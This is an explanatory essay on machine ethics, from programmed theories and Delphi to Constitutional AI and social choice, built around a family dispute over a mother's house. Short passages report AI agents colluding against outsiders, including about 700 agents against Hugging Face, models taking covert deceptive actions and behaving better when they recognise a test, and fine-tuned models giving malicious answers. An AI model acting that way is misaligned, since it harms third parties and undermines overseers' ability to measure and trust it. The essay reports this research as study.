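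The arrangement also works only if both siblings know the mediator's plan in advance and trust the mediator to follow it. Suppose that when both delegate, the mediator sometimes secretly favours the brother, which leaves the daughter with 0. She should still delegate unless this happens more than two-thirds of the time, because she gets 3 when the mediator follows the plan and only 1 if she refuses to delegate. But if a betrayal left her with −10, perhaps because she had given up her job in reliance on the plan, she should refuse once the risk exceeded about 15%.

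Enforcement is the harder requirement. People can refuse to delegate to the mediator, but once they have delegated, it must control what they do. Software can guarantee this when it also carries out the decision, as with a bid in an auction. It can write the brother's honest offer into the care plan, but it cannot make him drive to his mother's house every Tuesday. The family would need a contract to hold him to that, or would have to rely on his fear of his sister's reaction.

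In 2004, Tennenholtz proposed a way to do without a trusted third party. As van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge explain in *Program Equilibrium*, each player submits a program that can respond to the other player's program. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit one that cooperates if the two programs are identical. The player does not have to trust a mediator but does have to see the program the other side will actually run. That is difficult with commercial assistants, because the siblings might use the same model, but the brother could have privately instructed his copy to understate what he can afford.

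### What language models do

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such arrangements work with actual language models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. Five models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, made up six players, because Gemini 3 Flash played both with and without written reasoning. The researchers told each player to maximise its own points, so the results apply to agents that serve one side and do not show how the models would behave without that instruction.

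With no special arrangement, every player except GPT-4o nearly always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in three of the games. Tewolde and colleagues then tried four remedies and also simulated a society in which users gradually switch to whichever models earn the most. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

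| Arrangement | How it works | Average payoff | After users switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One game, no further contact | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation | New partners each round, who can see past behaviour | 0.23–0.32 | Not measured |
| Repetition | The same partners play many rounds | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | Players may delegate to a mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | Players agree on payments that depend on what each one does | 0.80 | 1.00 |

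Without repetition, mediation or contracts, competition for users slightly worsened outcomes because it drove out the more cooperative models. With any of these arrangements, competition improved outcomes because the models that handled the arrangement well also earned the most. This suggests that the rules around the agents can matter more than the agents' own generosity, at least in simple games.

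The differences between the remedies were less predictable. Reputation, which online marketplaces rely on heavily, did worst, although Tewolde and colleagues prove that all the remedies can support cooperation between rational players. Their proof for reputation requires players to also see the histories of their partners' past partners, but giving players this information lowered the score further. Models even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history.

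The models also had to design the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on which to use. In the prisoner's dilemma and a game about trust, 80–89% of the proposed mediators made delegating an equilibrium, but the share was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games. Each match-up ran only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the results for any single pairing. The games also state every payoff exactly, while the siblings have no exact payoffs to work from. An honest mistake about how many hours of care the mother needs could look like defection to the other side.

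### Cooperation at someone else's expense

These payoffs leave out the siblings' mother. Suppose both siblings use the same mediator to agree on selling her house and dividing the money. The mediator works perfectly and each sibling gains 3, but their mother loses 10, so the family as a whole is worse off by 4. If the assistants had distrusted each other and let the sale stall, each sibling would have gained only 1, but their mother would have kept her home.

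Tewolde and colleagues warn about collusion, in which agents cooperate with one another and disregard everyone else. Companies that agree to keep prices high cooperate in this sense, and a good mediator would help them do it. Agents can also coordinate to attack outsiders. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 700 agents did so against Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

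In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) draw a distinction that covers the mother's case. A system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever this does to others. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The difference lies mainly in what economists call externalities, effects on people who neither agreed to them nor were compensated.

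In one example, Mark builds a system to maximise engagement on a social network. It succeeds, but it also increases political polarisation. The software and the harm are the same whatever Mark wants, but the type of alignment failure depends on his aims. If he finds out and carries on regardless, the system has failed only in social alignment, because it is doing what he wants. If the polarisation dismays him, it has failed in direct alignment too, because the goal he gave it was narrower than his real one.

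### The assistant with a paying user

Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls a system, and note that these may be different parties, as they usually are with a commercial assistant. The company trains the assistant, the daughter pays for it and tells it what to do, and the mother has no say in its training or instructions. If the assistant keeps asking about the mother, the daughter may tire of it and cancel her subscription, so the company has a commercial reason to side with the daughter, as Cheng and colleagues warned.

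An assistant can serve everyone affected without being neutral. Korinek and Balwit point out that society accepts competing companies doing each other great damage if they obey the law and consumers benefit. In the same way, an assistant can press the daughter's case firmly and leave her brother's assistant to press his. But the mother has no assistant, so she relies on theirs to consider her interests.

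It also doesn't require a complete ranking of all possible outcomes, which no society has. How to combine conflicting moral views is a separate philosophical question. Korinek and Balwit ask only that a system never go against choices that society broadly agrees on. Nearly everyone would agree that an assistant should not help the daughter forge her mother's signature, but people would disagree about how much sleep she should lose to keep her mother at home.

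This makes social alignment more practical, but much less demanding than social wisdom. No widely accepted rule requires an adviser to mention a third person the user has left out, so an assistant could draft the daughter's letter to her brother, say nothing about what their mother wants, and still count as socially aligned.

Korinek and Balwit's remedies include taxes on harmful uses, assessments of a system's effects before its release, and rules that apply to AI systems directly as well as to the people who run them. They favour direct rules partly because some operators will ignore their obligations and some well-meaning ones will make mistakes. The siblings' dilemma provides another reason. If the law forbade every assistant to misstate what its user could afford, the daughter would gain nothing by switching to a less scrupulous one, so honest assistants would no longer lose customers.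 But the brother could still lie to his own assistant, which would then unknowingly pass on a false figure.

### Wisdom in communities

In *AI's missing ingredient*, an excerpt from his 2025 book *Shared Wisdom*, MIT professor Alex Pentland is less interested in making machines wise. He thinks that wisdom belongs to communities and that AI should help people deliberate without doing it for them.

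He bases his case on what earlier kinds of AI did to institutions. Methods for allocating resources worked well for planning delivery routes, but he says they failed disastrously when the Soviet Union applied them to its economy, because its models of society were too crude. In the 1980s, banks began to replace neighbourhood credit managers with automated systems. Decisions became more uniform, but the banks lost the managers' knowledge of local people, and more than half of community financial institutions disappeared over the following decades. Later, recommendation systems showed people what similar users liked, which let a few vocal people crowd out everyone else.

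In the banking example, credit managers in different neighbourhoods would have made different mistakes, so an applicant whom one turned down might have succeeded with another. Lenders that buy the same software make the same mistakes, so if one wrongly rejects an applicant, the others will too. Families could lose independent opinions in the same way. If the daughter, her brother and the mother's doctor all consult the same model and seem to agree, they may only be repeating its opinion.

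Pentland's history is less convincing as proof that AI caused all this. The Soviet economy had many other faults, and its planners adopted the mathematical methods only in part. In the same decades, American lawmakers made it easier for banks to merge and operate across state lines, which would have closed many small lenders even without any software. The neighbourhood managers were not necessarily wise, since knowing an applicant personally can make a lender more prejudiced as well as better informed.

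Communities also need members who will disagree with them. In *Socially-Minded Intelligence*, Bingley, Haslam and Wiles (2024) argue that a group does best when its members can act together or separately as the situation demands, and that a dissenter can save it from a mistaken consensus. They add that an individual may reasonably leave a group whose goals they no longer share. If the rest of the family and their neighbours think the mother should move, a tool that only helped them reach agreement would put more pressure on her. A better one would help her explain why she wants to stay and make sure the others read her explanation before they discussed a sale.

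Pentland's approach still requires judgement in the machine, because someone has to design that tool and decide who takes part in the discussion. It also works only at human speed. A family can meet to talk about a house, but people can't meet about each of the thousands of bids that a company's agents make in an hour. They would have to discuss the rules for those bids beforehand, including what a mediator may agree to and who can challenge the agreement afterwards.

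## How have researchers tried to make machines ethical?

Even if a company has good rules for its agents, a machine still has to apply them and act sensibly in situations they don't cover. Some researchers work top-down, starting from general principles and deriving verdicts on particular cases. Others work bottom-up, collecting many judged cases and having a program find the pattern in them. Mixed methods use principles to correct the pattern, or the reverse. The methods also differ in how openly they represent ethics, since people can read a principle written in code but can't read one from the billions of numbers in a neural network.

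### Programming a theory

The simplest top-down method is to choose a moral theory and write it as a program. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes one such program, Jeremy. It follows the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's version of utilitarianism, in which the right action is the one likely to produce the most pleasure minus displeasure, counting everyone equally. For each action, the user names the people affected and estimates how it will feel to each of them, from very pleasurable (2) to very displeasurable (−2), and how likely that is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the results.

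Suppose the daughter who wants her mother's house sold enters these estimates:

| Person | Sell the house | Keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 |
| Brother | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0 |
| Mother | −2 × 0.8 = −1.6 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Jeremy would recommend selling. It cannot take into account that the mother owns the house and is entitled to decide. The result also depends on the daughter's guesses. If she had rated her mother's pleasure at staying as "very likely" instead of "somewhat likely", keeping the house would have scored 0.8, more than selling.

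Anderson and colleagues think a machine could follow act utilitarianism at least as well as a person, since it would do the arithmetic strictly and impartially. They abandoned the theory because they believe it is wrong. It can permit killing one person to save five, which most ethicists reject.

Other researchers turned to theories of duty. Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues showed how to express obligations and permissions in formal logic, so that designers could prove that a robot would take only permitted actions. The proof guarantees that the robot obeys its code of ethics, but somebody still has to supply a good code. Tom Powers considered automating Immanuel Kant's test of whether one could will that everybody act on the same rule. His machine would check each new rule for contradictions with those it had already accepted. If it found one, it would need a reason to reject the new rule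 other than the order in which it had considered them.

A programmed theory is easy to inspect, and it gives an answer for any case its inputs can describe. But the designer must already know which theory is right, and any mistake in the theory carries over into every case.

### Learning a principle from judged cases

Anderson and colleagues then tried a theory with several duties. The philosopher W. D. Ross held that people have a number of "prima facie" duties, such as keeping promises and not causing harm, each binding unless a stronger one overrides it. Ross left people to decide by intuition which duty is stronger in a given case. Anderson and colleagues worried that this would let people justify whatever they felt like doing, so they set out to learn a rule for deciding between duties from cases on which ethicists agree.

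The MedEthEx system deals with one medical dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment that a health worker recommends, and the worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. MedEthEx scores both actions on the duties to avoid harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy.

- For avoiding harm, +2 means that the action will probably prevent severe harm and −2 that it will probably lead to severe harm that someone could have prevented.
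- For doing good, +2 means that the action will probably improve the patient's life significantly and −2 that the other action would have done so.
- For autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting scores +2 if the worker believes that the refusal is fully autonomous, and +1 if not.

The system learned from four cases. The scores below are in the order harm, good, autonomy, and the last column shows the better action's scores minus the worse action's.

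| What the patient refuses, and why | Try again | Accept | Right action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would probably save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept | −4, −4, +3 |
| A drug that would ease some symptoms of a passing virus, because of a false rumour | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept | 0, −2, +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again | +2, +2, −2 |
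| Safe surgery to remove a large growth on his face, probably because of depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again | 0, +4, −2 |

Giving each duty a fixed positive weight and adding up the weighted scores cannot produce the verdicts in both the chemotherapy and antibiotic cases. In the chemotherapy case, two points of harm and two of good together outweigh two points of autonomy. With fixed weights, four points of harm and four of good would then outweigh four points of autonomy, and therefore also three. But in the antibiotic case, three points of autonomy outweigh four of harm and four of good.

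MedEthEx therefore uses inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. It reverses each of the four cases to get four wrong verdicts, and looks for conditions that all the right verdicts meet and none of the wrong ones do. It found four sets of conditions. One action is better than another if the differences in its favour satisfy any row of this table:

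| Rule | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Any | Any | At least +3 |
| B | At least −1 | At least −3 | At least −1 |
| C | At least +1 | Any | At least −2 |
| D | Any | At least +3 | At least −2 |

In the chemotherapy case, the differences in favour of trying again are +2, +2 and −2. Rule A fails because −2 is less than +3, and rule B fails because −2 is less than −1. Rule C holds because +2 is at least +1 and −2 is exactly the minimum for autonomy, so the worker should try again. The program can check this by testing the opposite action, accepting, whose differences of −2, −2 and +2 satisfy none of the rules.

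The four rules mean that a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or deprive the patient of a great benefit. The dilemma has only 18 possible versions, because there are three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy. Rule A settles the nine in which the refusal is fully autonomous, B settles two more, C settles six, and D settles the last. Four judged cases were therefore enough to decide the other 14.

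Anderson and colleagues consider this result philosophically valuable because it fits Ross's view that harming someone is worse than failing to help. It also shows that much of the moral judgement happens before the program starts. Suppose the man had refused the antibiotic because of a rumour. Accepting his refusal would score one point less on autonomy, so rule C would apply and the worker should argue with him. His life may depend on that one point, which a person has to assign. A fully autonomous decision must rest on enough understanding and be free of outside pressure, pain, irrational fear and values that will probably change. A health worker who found the man's religion irrational could easily score his refusal +1. MedEthEx asks its user questions to help with the scoring, but answering them still requires judgement about the man.

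Another problem is that different ethical theories can lead to the same verdict. Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do machines have prima facie duties?*, defend a form of utilitarianism that aims for good enough outcomes instead of the best ones. They argue that it gives the same answer as the Andersons' duties when a robot must decide whether to override an elderly patient's wishes. If so, agreement on the verdict in such a case cannot show that the duties are the right explanation for it.

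### Finding the duties as well

Unlike its predecessor MedEthEx, which started with a fixed list of duties, GenEth builds its list as it goes along, using contradictions between cases. Anderson and Anderson (2015) explain in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* that if an ethicist enters two cases with identical scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth flags the conflict. The ethicist must then change a verdict, add a feature that differs between the cases, or score an existing feature more finely.

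One GenEth example is a car that can take control from its driver. From six cases, GenEth learned a rule that lets drivers speed if they may be saving a life, such as when the car's navigation is set for a hospital. Under the rule, an action is preferable whenever it is better than the alternative at keeping the car in its lane, and also whenever it is better at preventing a collision. If a driver swerved out of her lane to avoid a child, taking control would keep the car in its lane, but leaving her alone would prevent a collision, so the rule would make each action preferable to the other.

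This happens because GenEth looks for the most general rule that fits its cases, and none of the six involved leaving a lane to save someone. Anderson and Anderson accept that such a rule is provisional and that further cases would refine it. This approach is reasonable if an ethicist finds the cases where the rule fails before a driver encounters them.

Because the rule consists of separate parts, an inspector can trace each decision to the part that produced it and to the cases that part was based on. If the car took control wrongly, its makers could find the example that caused the mistake. None of the later methods lets people trace decisions so directly.

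Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's rules with 28 questions in four areas: medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and driving. Five ethicists gave 140 answers, and 123 (88%) matched the system's. That figure overstates the system's success, because 60% of the questions came from its training cases and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without her, 95 of 112 answers (85%) matched. A majority of the ethicists still agreed with the system on every question.

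Refusal of treatment caused the most disagreement. In 2006 the team had chosen medicine partly because its ethicists agreed more than others did, so this disagreement suggests that consensus may be limited. Anderson and Anderson argue that machines should not make decisions where ethicists have no consensus. They also expect people to agree more about how machines should treat humans than about how humans should treat one another. That may be true for the prototype robot they built to remind care home residents to take their tablets, but it will not help an assistant that advises a family, because the daughter mostly asks how she should treat her mother and brother.

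### Learning verdicts from a crowd

A bottom-up system can work without duties, scores or ethicists. The best-known example is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. A user could type in almost any situation, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and Delphi returned a short verdict, in this case "it's bad".

Researchers trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgements. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the paper released with Delphi, explains that they compiled the collection from existing datasets and kept the judgements of the paid online workers who had labelled them. About 1.5 million of the judgements came from a single dataset of everyday social norms. To build Delphi, the researchers trained UNICORN, a language model with 11 billion parameters that could already answer common-sense questions, to predict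 the workers' judgements.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed account more than three years later, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. They report that Delphi matched the crowd's verdict on 92.8% of examples it had not seen. GPT-3 scored 60.2%, or 82.8% with examples in its prompt, and GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples. These scores are now only of historical interest, and the comparison favoured Delphi because it alone had trained on the same crowd's labels. Delphi also reached 86.9% after training on just 0.1% of the examples, at most 1,700 judgements. The underlying model had evidently learned most of what it needed from ordinary text, and training on the rest of the Norm Bank added about six percentage points.

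Delphi was good at adjusting its judgments to added details. It labeled killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations of this kind and found that added context always moved Delphi's verdict in the same direction as people's. When they also compared how far the verdicts moved, agreement fell to 74.5%.

The public soon found questions that Delphi answered badly. It said that a white man walking towards you at night was "okay" but, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, gave a clearly racist answer about a black man. IFLScience's *Ethical AI Trained to Offer Moral Advice* repeats an example from Vox in which a user asked whether to commit genocide "if it makes everybody happy" and Delphi answered "you should". Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated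 spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Within days the institute added a disclaimer, and soon afterwards it required users to accept terms before asking anything.

Jiang and colleagues later measured the bias more systematically. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people to make statements such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted any disagreement from Delphi as an error. Delphi was wrong on 1.3% of the 8,094 statements, but on about 6% of those that described people by wealth or class. Errors fell to 0.2% when the statements said what rights people *should* have. Delphi had apparently learned both that poor people often lack property and that most people think this is wrong. Nothing in its training kept these two facts separate, as a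 moral adviser must.

### What a crowd's verdict is worth

Jiang and colleagues defend their method by citing the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that one could discover moral principles by studying people's judgements of particular cases. They add that using many people's judgements leaves less room for researchers' own values. But Rawls wanted the considered judgements of competent judges, whereas the Norm Bank contains quick judgements by crowdworkers, most of them white, educated and American. Delphi's output reflected this when it classed eating with the left hand in India as normal, although people there consider it unclean.

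Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that the whole task is misconceived. At best, a model like Delphi predicts how a certain group of people would have answered at a certain time. That might be useful to a sociologist if it worked better than a survey. But they see ethics as a continuing argument in which people challenge accepted norms, and averaging existing opinions leaves no place for those challenges. They also reject the claim that Delphi only describes morality, because users who get the answer "it's wrong" are being told what to do.

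The reply that Delphi merely predicts opinion would be stronger if its answers were worded as predictions, such as "Most of our American participants would call this rude." A user could reasonably ignore that kind of description. The objection about averages is weaker than it looks, because minority views can be mistaken too, and most everyday questions, such as whether to wear pyjamas to a funeral, don't require challenging the majority's moral views. The objection matters much more for questions on which the majority has a record of being wrong.

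Talat and colleagues also find faults in the data that more examples would not fix. Many of the judgements are not moral. Delphi labels drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", which is a matter of health, and its answer that Mormons shouldn't drink coffee reflects a religious rule. The situations are also described in a few words, with hardly any context. "Selling my mother's house" could be theft or a kindness depending on what she has said, and a program that must answer immediately has to assume one or the other.

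Delphi gives moral verdicts without reasons, so its reasoning is nearly impossible to inspect. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) therefore had to study it experimentally, putting questions to it online to find out which moral theory its answers resembled most. Researchers can learn something this way, but it does not help a user who wants to know why she should not do something.

### Putting principles back

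Rawls later concluded that judgements about cases were not enough and that principles of justice must also correct them. Philosophers call this adjustment in both directions reflective equilibrium. The Andersons used a version of it with ethicists' cases, and Jiang and colleagues tried two versions with Delphi.

One approach was to fill gaps in the data. Delphi had publicly given bad answers to questions about race and about trading lives for benefits, so the researchers paid people to judge those questions and retrained the model. Its error rate on the human rights test fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. The new judgements still came from a crowd, but the researchers made a moral decision when they chose which questions needed more of them.

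The other version combines Delphi with explicit rules. Given the phrase "mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good", the system splits it into "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good" and generates other wordings. It gets Delphi's verdict on each piece, then applies ten general moral rules, such as one against killing. Next it links verdicts that ought to agree, such as those on two wordings of the same act. Some verdicts will conflict, so the system searches for the set that is consistent with the most links and discards the other verdicts as errors.

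With this design, if the system approved of a terrible act, an inspector could see whether Delphi misjudged part of it or a rule failed to apply. The design also assumes more about ethics than Delphi did, because somebody chose the ten rules. And it inherits a problem from Ross, since a consistent set of verdicts can still be wrong. "Keep the promise" and "spare her feelings" may both be sound, and counting broken links will not show which should take priority.

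### Training on a written statement of values

Language models made another mixed method possible because they can work with principles written in ordinary English. A developer can write down how an assistant should behave and use that text to produce training data. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic described the first well-known version in *Constitutional AI*.

The method has two stages. In the first, a model answers a troublesome request, and the developers instruct it to criticise and rewrite its answer according to one principle from a list. They then train the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model writes two answers to the same request, and a grader model estimates which one better fits a given principle. The developers use these comparisons to train a scoring model, whose scores are the reward in reinforcement learning.

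Suppose the principle is to consider everyone whom the advice affects. Answer A drafts the daughter's letter to her brother. Answer B also drafts it, but first asks whether anyone has spoken to her mother. If the grader puts the chance that B is better at 80%, the scoring model learns scores for which

1 / (1 + e^−(score of B − score of A)) = 0.8.

The gap between the scores is then the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2, or about 1.4. At 99% it would be about 4.6. After many thousands of such comparisons, the assistant asks about absent people more often, including in conversations unrelated to houses.

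*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method that OpenAI uses with models that reason in writing before they answer. A model first receives a request along with the relevant safety policy, and writes out reasoning that applies the policy. A grader that also has the policy selects the good examples. The developers then remove the policy from the prompts and train the model on these examples, so that it learns to recall the policy and reason from it without seeing it in the prompt.

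In both methods, the text affects the model only through the examples and scores it helps to produce, whereas the Andersons put their rules directly into their system. The grader interprets the text in each case. If it scored moralising as concern, the assistant would learn to lecture. The grader's standard for considerate behaviour comes largely from the large body of human writing it was trained on, so crowd opinion still influences the assistant, though less visibly than in Delphi.

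As a result, the document is much easier to inspect than the machine. Anyone can read and criticise its principles, which was never possible with Delphi's. An assistant can also cite a principle when someone asks for its reasons. But models can make up such reasons, and no one can trace an answer to a sentence of the document the way they can trace GenEth's answers to a case.

### Rules and judgement in two documents

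The two best-known documents differ in approach. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, and explains its reasons at length so that the model might come to agree with them. It does not commit to one moral theory. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024 and revised several times since, is organised around a chain of command. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product, then those of the user. Below these are defaults that developers or users may change.

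They also differ over whether a model should have aims of its own. Anthropic hopes that Claude will be a good and wise agent that cares about the people its actions affect. The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell the assistant to pursue no goals except those that follow from the Spec and from legitimate instructions. Under OpenAI's approach, the assistant's concern for the mother would have to come from a written rule or from what the daughter presumably wants, while under Anthropic's it could come from the model's values. In a negotiation, however, the constitution asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side but not to represent its interests. Claude could therefore argue the daughter's case against her brother, as long as it did not deceive him.

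In practice the difference is one of degree. Anthropic's constitution lists a few things Claude must never do, whatever the argument for them, such as helping someone make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. It treats honesty almost as strictly, ruling out even white lies. It also gives human oversight of AI priority over Claude's other ethical judgements, because training might have given Claude bad values without anyone noticing. The Model Spec tells the assistant to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as the letter, and illustrates many of its rules with examples of better and worse replies.

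Fixed rules are easier to check than judgement and harder to argue away. If the rule is "never help forge a signature", an inspector can test the assistant with a hundred forgery requests and count the failures. Judgement handles unforeseen cases better. A rule to recommend professional help whenever a user is upset would be useless to a psychiatrist who wants to talk about her own bad day. But a patient user who supplies the right considerations can talk an assistant that relies only on judgement into acts it should refuse. These trade-offs are a good reason to reserve fixed rules for acts that are nearly always wrong and would do enormous harm, and to leave matters such as most family quarrels to judgement. Whose values the documents should contain is a separate philosophical question.

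### Which kind of training carries over to new cases?

Another of Anthropic's arguments for judgement is that a model may learn more from a narrow rule than its developers intended. A model that must send every upset user to a therapist, even when this does not help, might learn that it is the kind of assistant that puts protecting itself before helping people, and could then act that way in quite different situations.

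A 2025 experiment makes this plausible. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with hidden security flaws and didn't warn them. The model then gave malicious answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for flawed code to teach a security class. Since the code was the same, the model had apparently generalized from the kind of conduct the examples implied.

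This supports giving a model reasons, but it does not show that rules generalise badly. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models to reason from a short text that forbade covert action and deception. In tests that differed from the training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. Part of this improvement may not be real, because the trained models more often recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition itself reduced covert behaviour.

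An earlier experiment compared general and specific principles more directly. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained models on a single principle, roughly "do what is best for humanity." The largest models became broadly harmless and expressed no particular desire for power, even though the principle did not mention power. Longer lists of specific principles still gave better control over particular kinds of harm. General principles therefore seem useful for covering a wide range of situations and specific ones for controlling behavior in particular cases, which is roughly how both companies use them.

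None of these experiments trained one copy of a model on a document of rules and another on a document of reasons, then compared their advice on ordinary moral questions. Developers could feasibly do this by writing both documents to require identical behaviour in, for example, medical and business cases, and training each copy until the two scored equally well. They would then test both copies on family questions, which neither document covered, changing one fact at a time to see which copy's advice changed for the right reason.

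## Which philosophical questions have to be settled?

A company that trains an assistant on a written statement of values has to decide whose values to write down. It also has to make assumptions about whether moral questions have correct answers, whether a machine can be wise or moral at all, and how far people should rely on a machine's moral advice. Philosophers will not agree on these questions before the next model comes out, so developers need a reasonable way to proceed without settled answers.

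### Whose ethics?

One possible answer to the question of whose ethical views an AI system should follow is everyone's. Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's views into one decision, and Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, applies it to proposals for AI systems that act on the combined ethical views of society. The best argument for such proposals is that programmers have no special right to decide how a machine should treat everyone else. The proposals also appeal to engineers who would rather not do ethics, since the system would find out what society thinks and act on that. Baum replies that engineers would still have to make ethical decisions, because society has no single combined view. They would have to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them.

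A self-driving car that learns from its passengers reflects only their preferences. They may want to arrive sooner, while everyone else would prefer the car to use less energy. One study that Baum cites found that energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on the car's programming. An assistant that learns from its users' ratings has the same bias. If a daughter who wants her mother's house sold asks it for advice, only the daughter can rate the answer. Including more people solves this problem but raises the question of whom to include and how. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, so leaving out children would exclude many people. Future generations cannot answer a survey, and if AI systems could vote, anyone could win a vote by making more copies of them.

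People's values are difficult to measure because people do not have one consistent set of views. An environmentalist who believes that cars should go slowly may drive fast herself, so a system will learn different values from watching her than from asking her. Researchers have also tried to measure how much less people value future gains and losses than present ones. Across 41 studies, these discount rates ranged from −6%, at which the future is worth more than the present, to infinity, at which it is worth nothing.

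Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed measuring people's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what they would want if they knew more and thought better. Baum doubts that more thought always improves people's ethics. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning led him to conclude that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. To judge whether Benatar is right, one has to rely on one's own moral views, and the procedure was supposed to make that unnecessary.

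Suppose the designers have settled all this and ask three groups of equal size how an assistant should respond when the daughter wants a letter to persuade her brother to sell. Under policy A, it writes the letter. Under policy B, it writes the letter and asks what the mother wants. Under policy C, it writes nothing until somebody has asked the mother.

| Group | Ranking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | An assistant should do what its user asks |
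| 2 | B, C, A | The mother's wishes should come up, preferably without delaying the letter |
| 3 | C, A, B | The mother must have her say, and a question that the daughter can ignore only eases her conscience |

Suppose three groups vote on policies A, B and C. Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Every policy loses to another by two groups to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. In practice, it gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If the groups first choose between A and B and then put the winner against C, the result is C. Starting with B against C produces A, and starting with C against A produces B.

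A better voting rule will not remove the problem entirely. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule based only on people's rankings can meet four modest conditions at once. The conditions are that the rule always produces a consistent group ranking, follows any preference that everyone shares, decides between two options only by how people rank those two, and does not simply copy one person's ranking.

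Designers can escape Arrow's result by asking how strongly people feel. Say the groups score the policies out of 10. Group 1 gives A 10, B 8 and C 0, group 2 gives B 10, C 6 and A 0, and group 3 gives C 10, A 3 and B 0. B wins with 18 points, against 16 for C and 13 for A. But somebody has to decide whether a 10 means the same in every group. If group 3 really cares twice as much as the others, its scores should count double, and C wins with 26. Some people also hold values they refuse to trade at all. Baum imagines one person who would absolutely forbid excessive pollution and another who would absolutely forbid any limit on how people drive.

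Kevin Baum and Slavkovik distinguish social aggregation from moral aggregation in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. Combining the three groups' rankings is social aggregation, while weighing the mother's love of her home against the daughter's exhaustion is moral aggregation. A single adviser would have to weigh those interests even if nobody else had an opinion. A developer who has only counted votes has not weighed them, though each voter may have tried to.

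Any system that follows society's views also gives people a reason to change those views, or to change who belongs to society. Seth Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* mentions fertility policy and genocide as ways to change who belongs. Ordinary argument changes people's values too, so designers would need some ethical standard to tell legitimate influence from manipulation.

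Baum concludes that these decisions matter more than whether a system follows society or a theory that its designers chose in advance. He is right that designers cannot abstain, but the argument from fairness is stronger than he suggests. He accepts that a social procedure can reduce how much designers impose on others, and this reduction may be worthwhile. People who will never agree about abortion can often agree to give each person one vote, and they can check whether the company followed that rule.

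### Asking which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) propose moral graph elicitation, in which people say what they value in a particular situation and then judge which of two values is wiser there. The method does not rely on voting for values or averaging them. They object that averages ignore context, since medicine and parenthood each have their own values, and that averages favour common values over better ones that few people have reached yet.

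A value is a set of things that a person pays attention to when choosing and regards as part of living well. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might look for somewhere quiet enough to talk intimately, which reflects a value. She will also check that the restaurant is open, but only as a means to an end. One value is wiser than another in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second. The first may make clear what was really important about the second, or balance it against something that the second left out.

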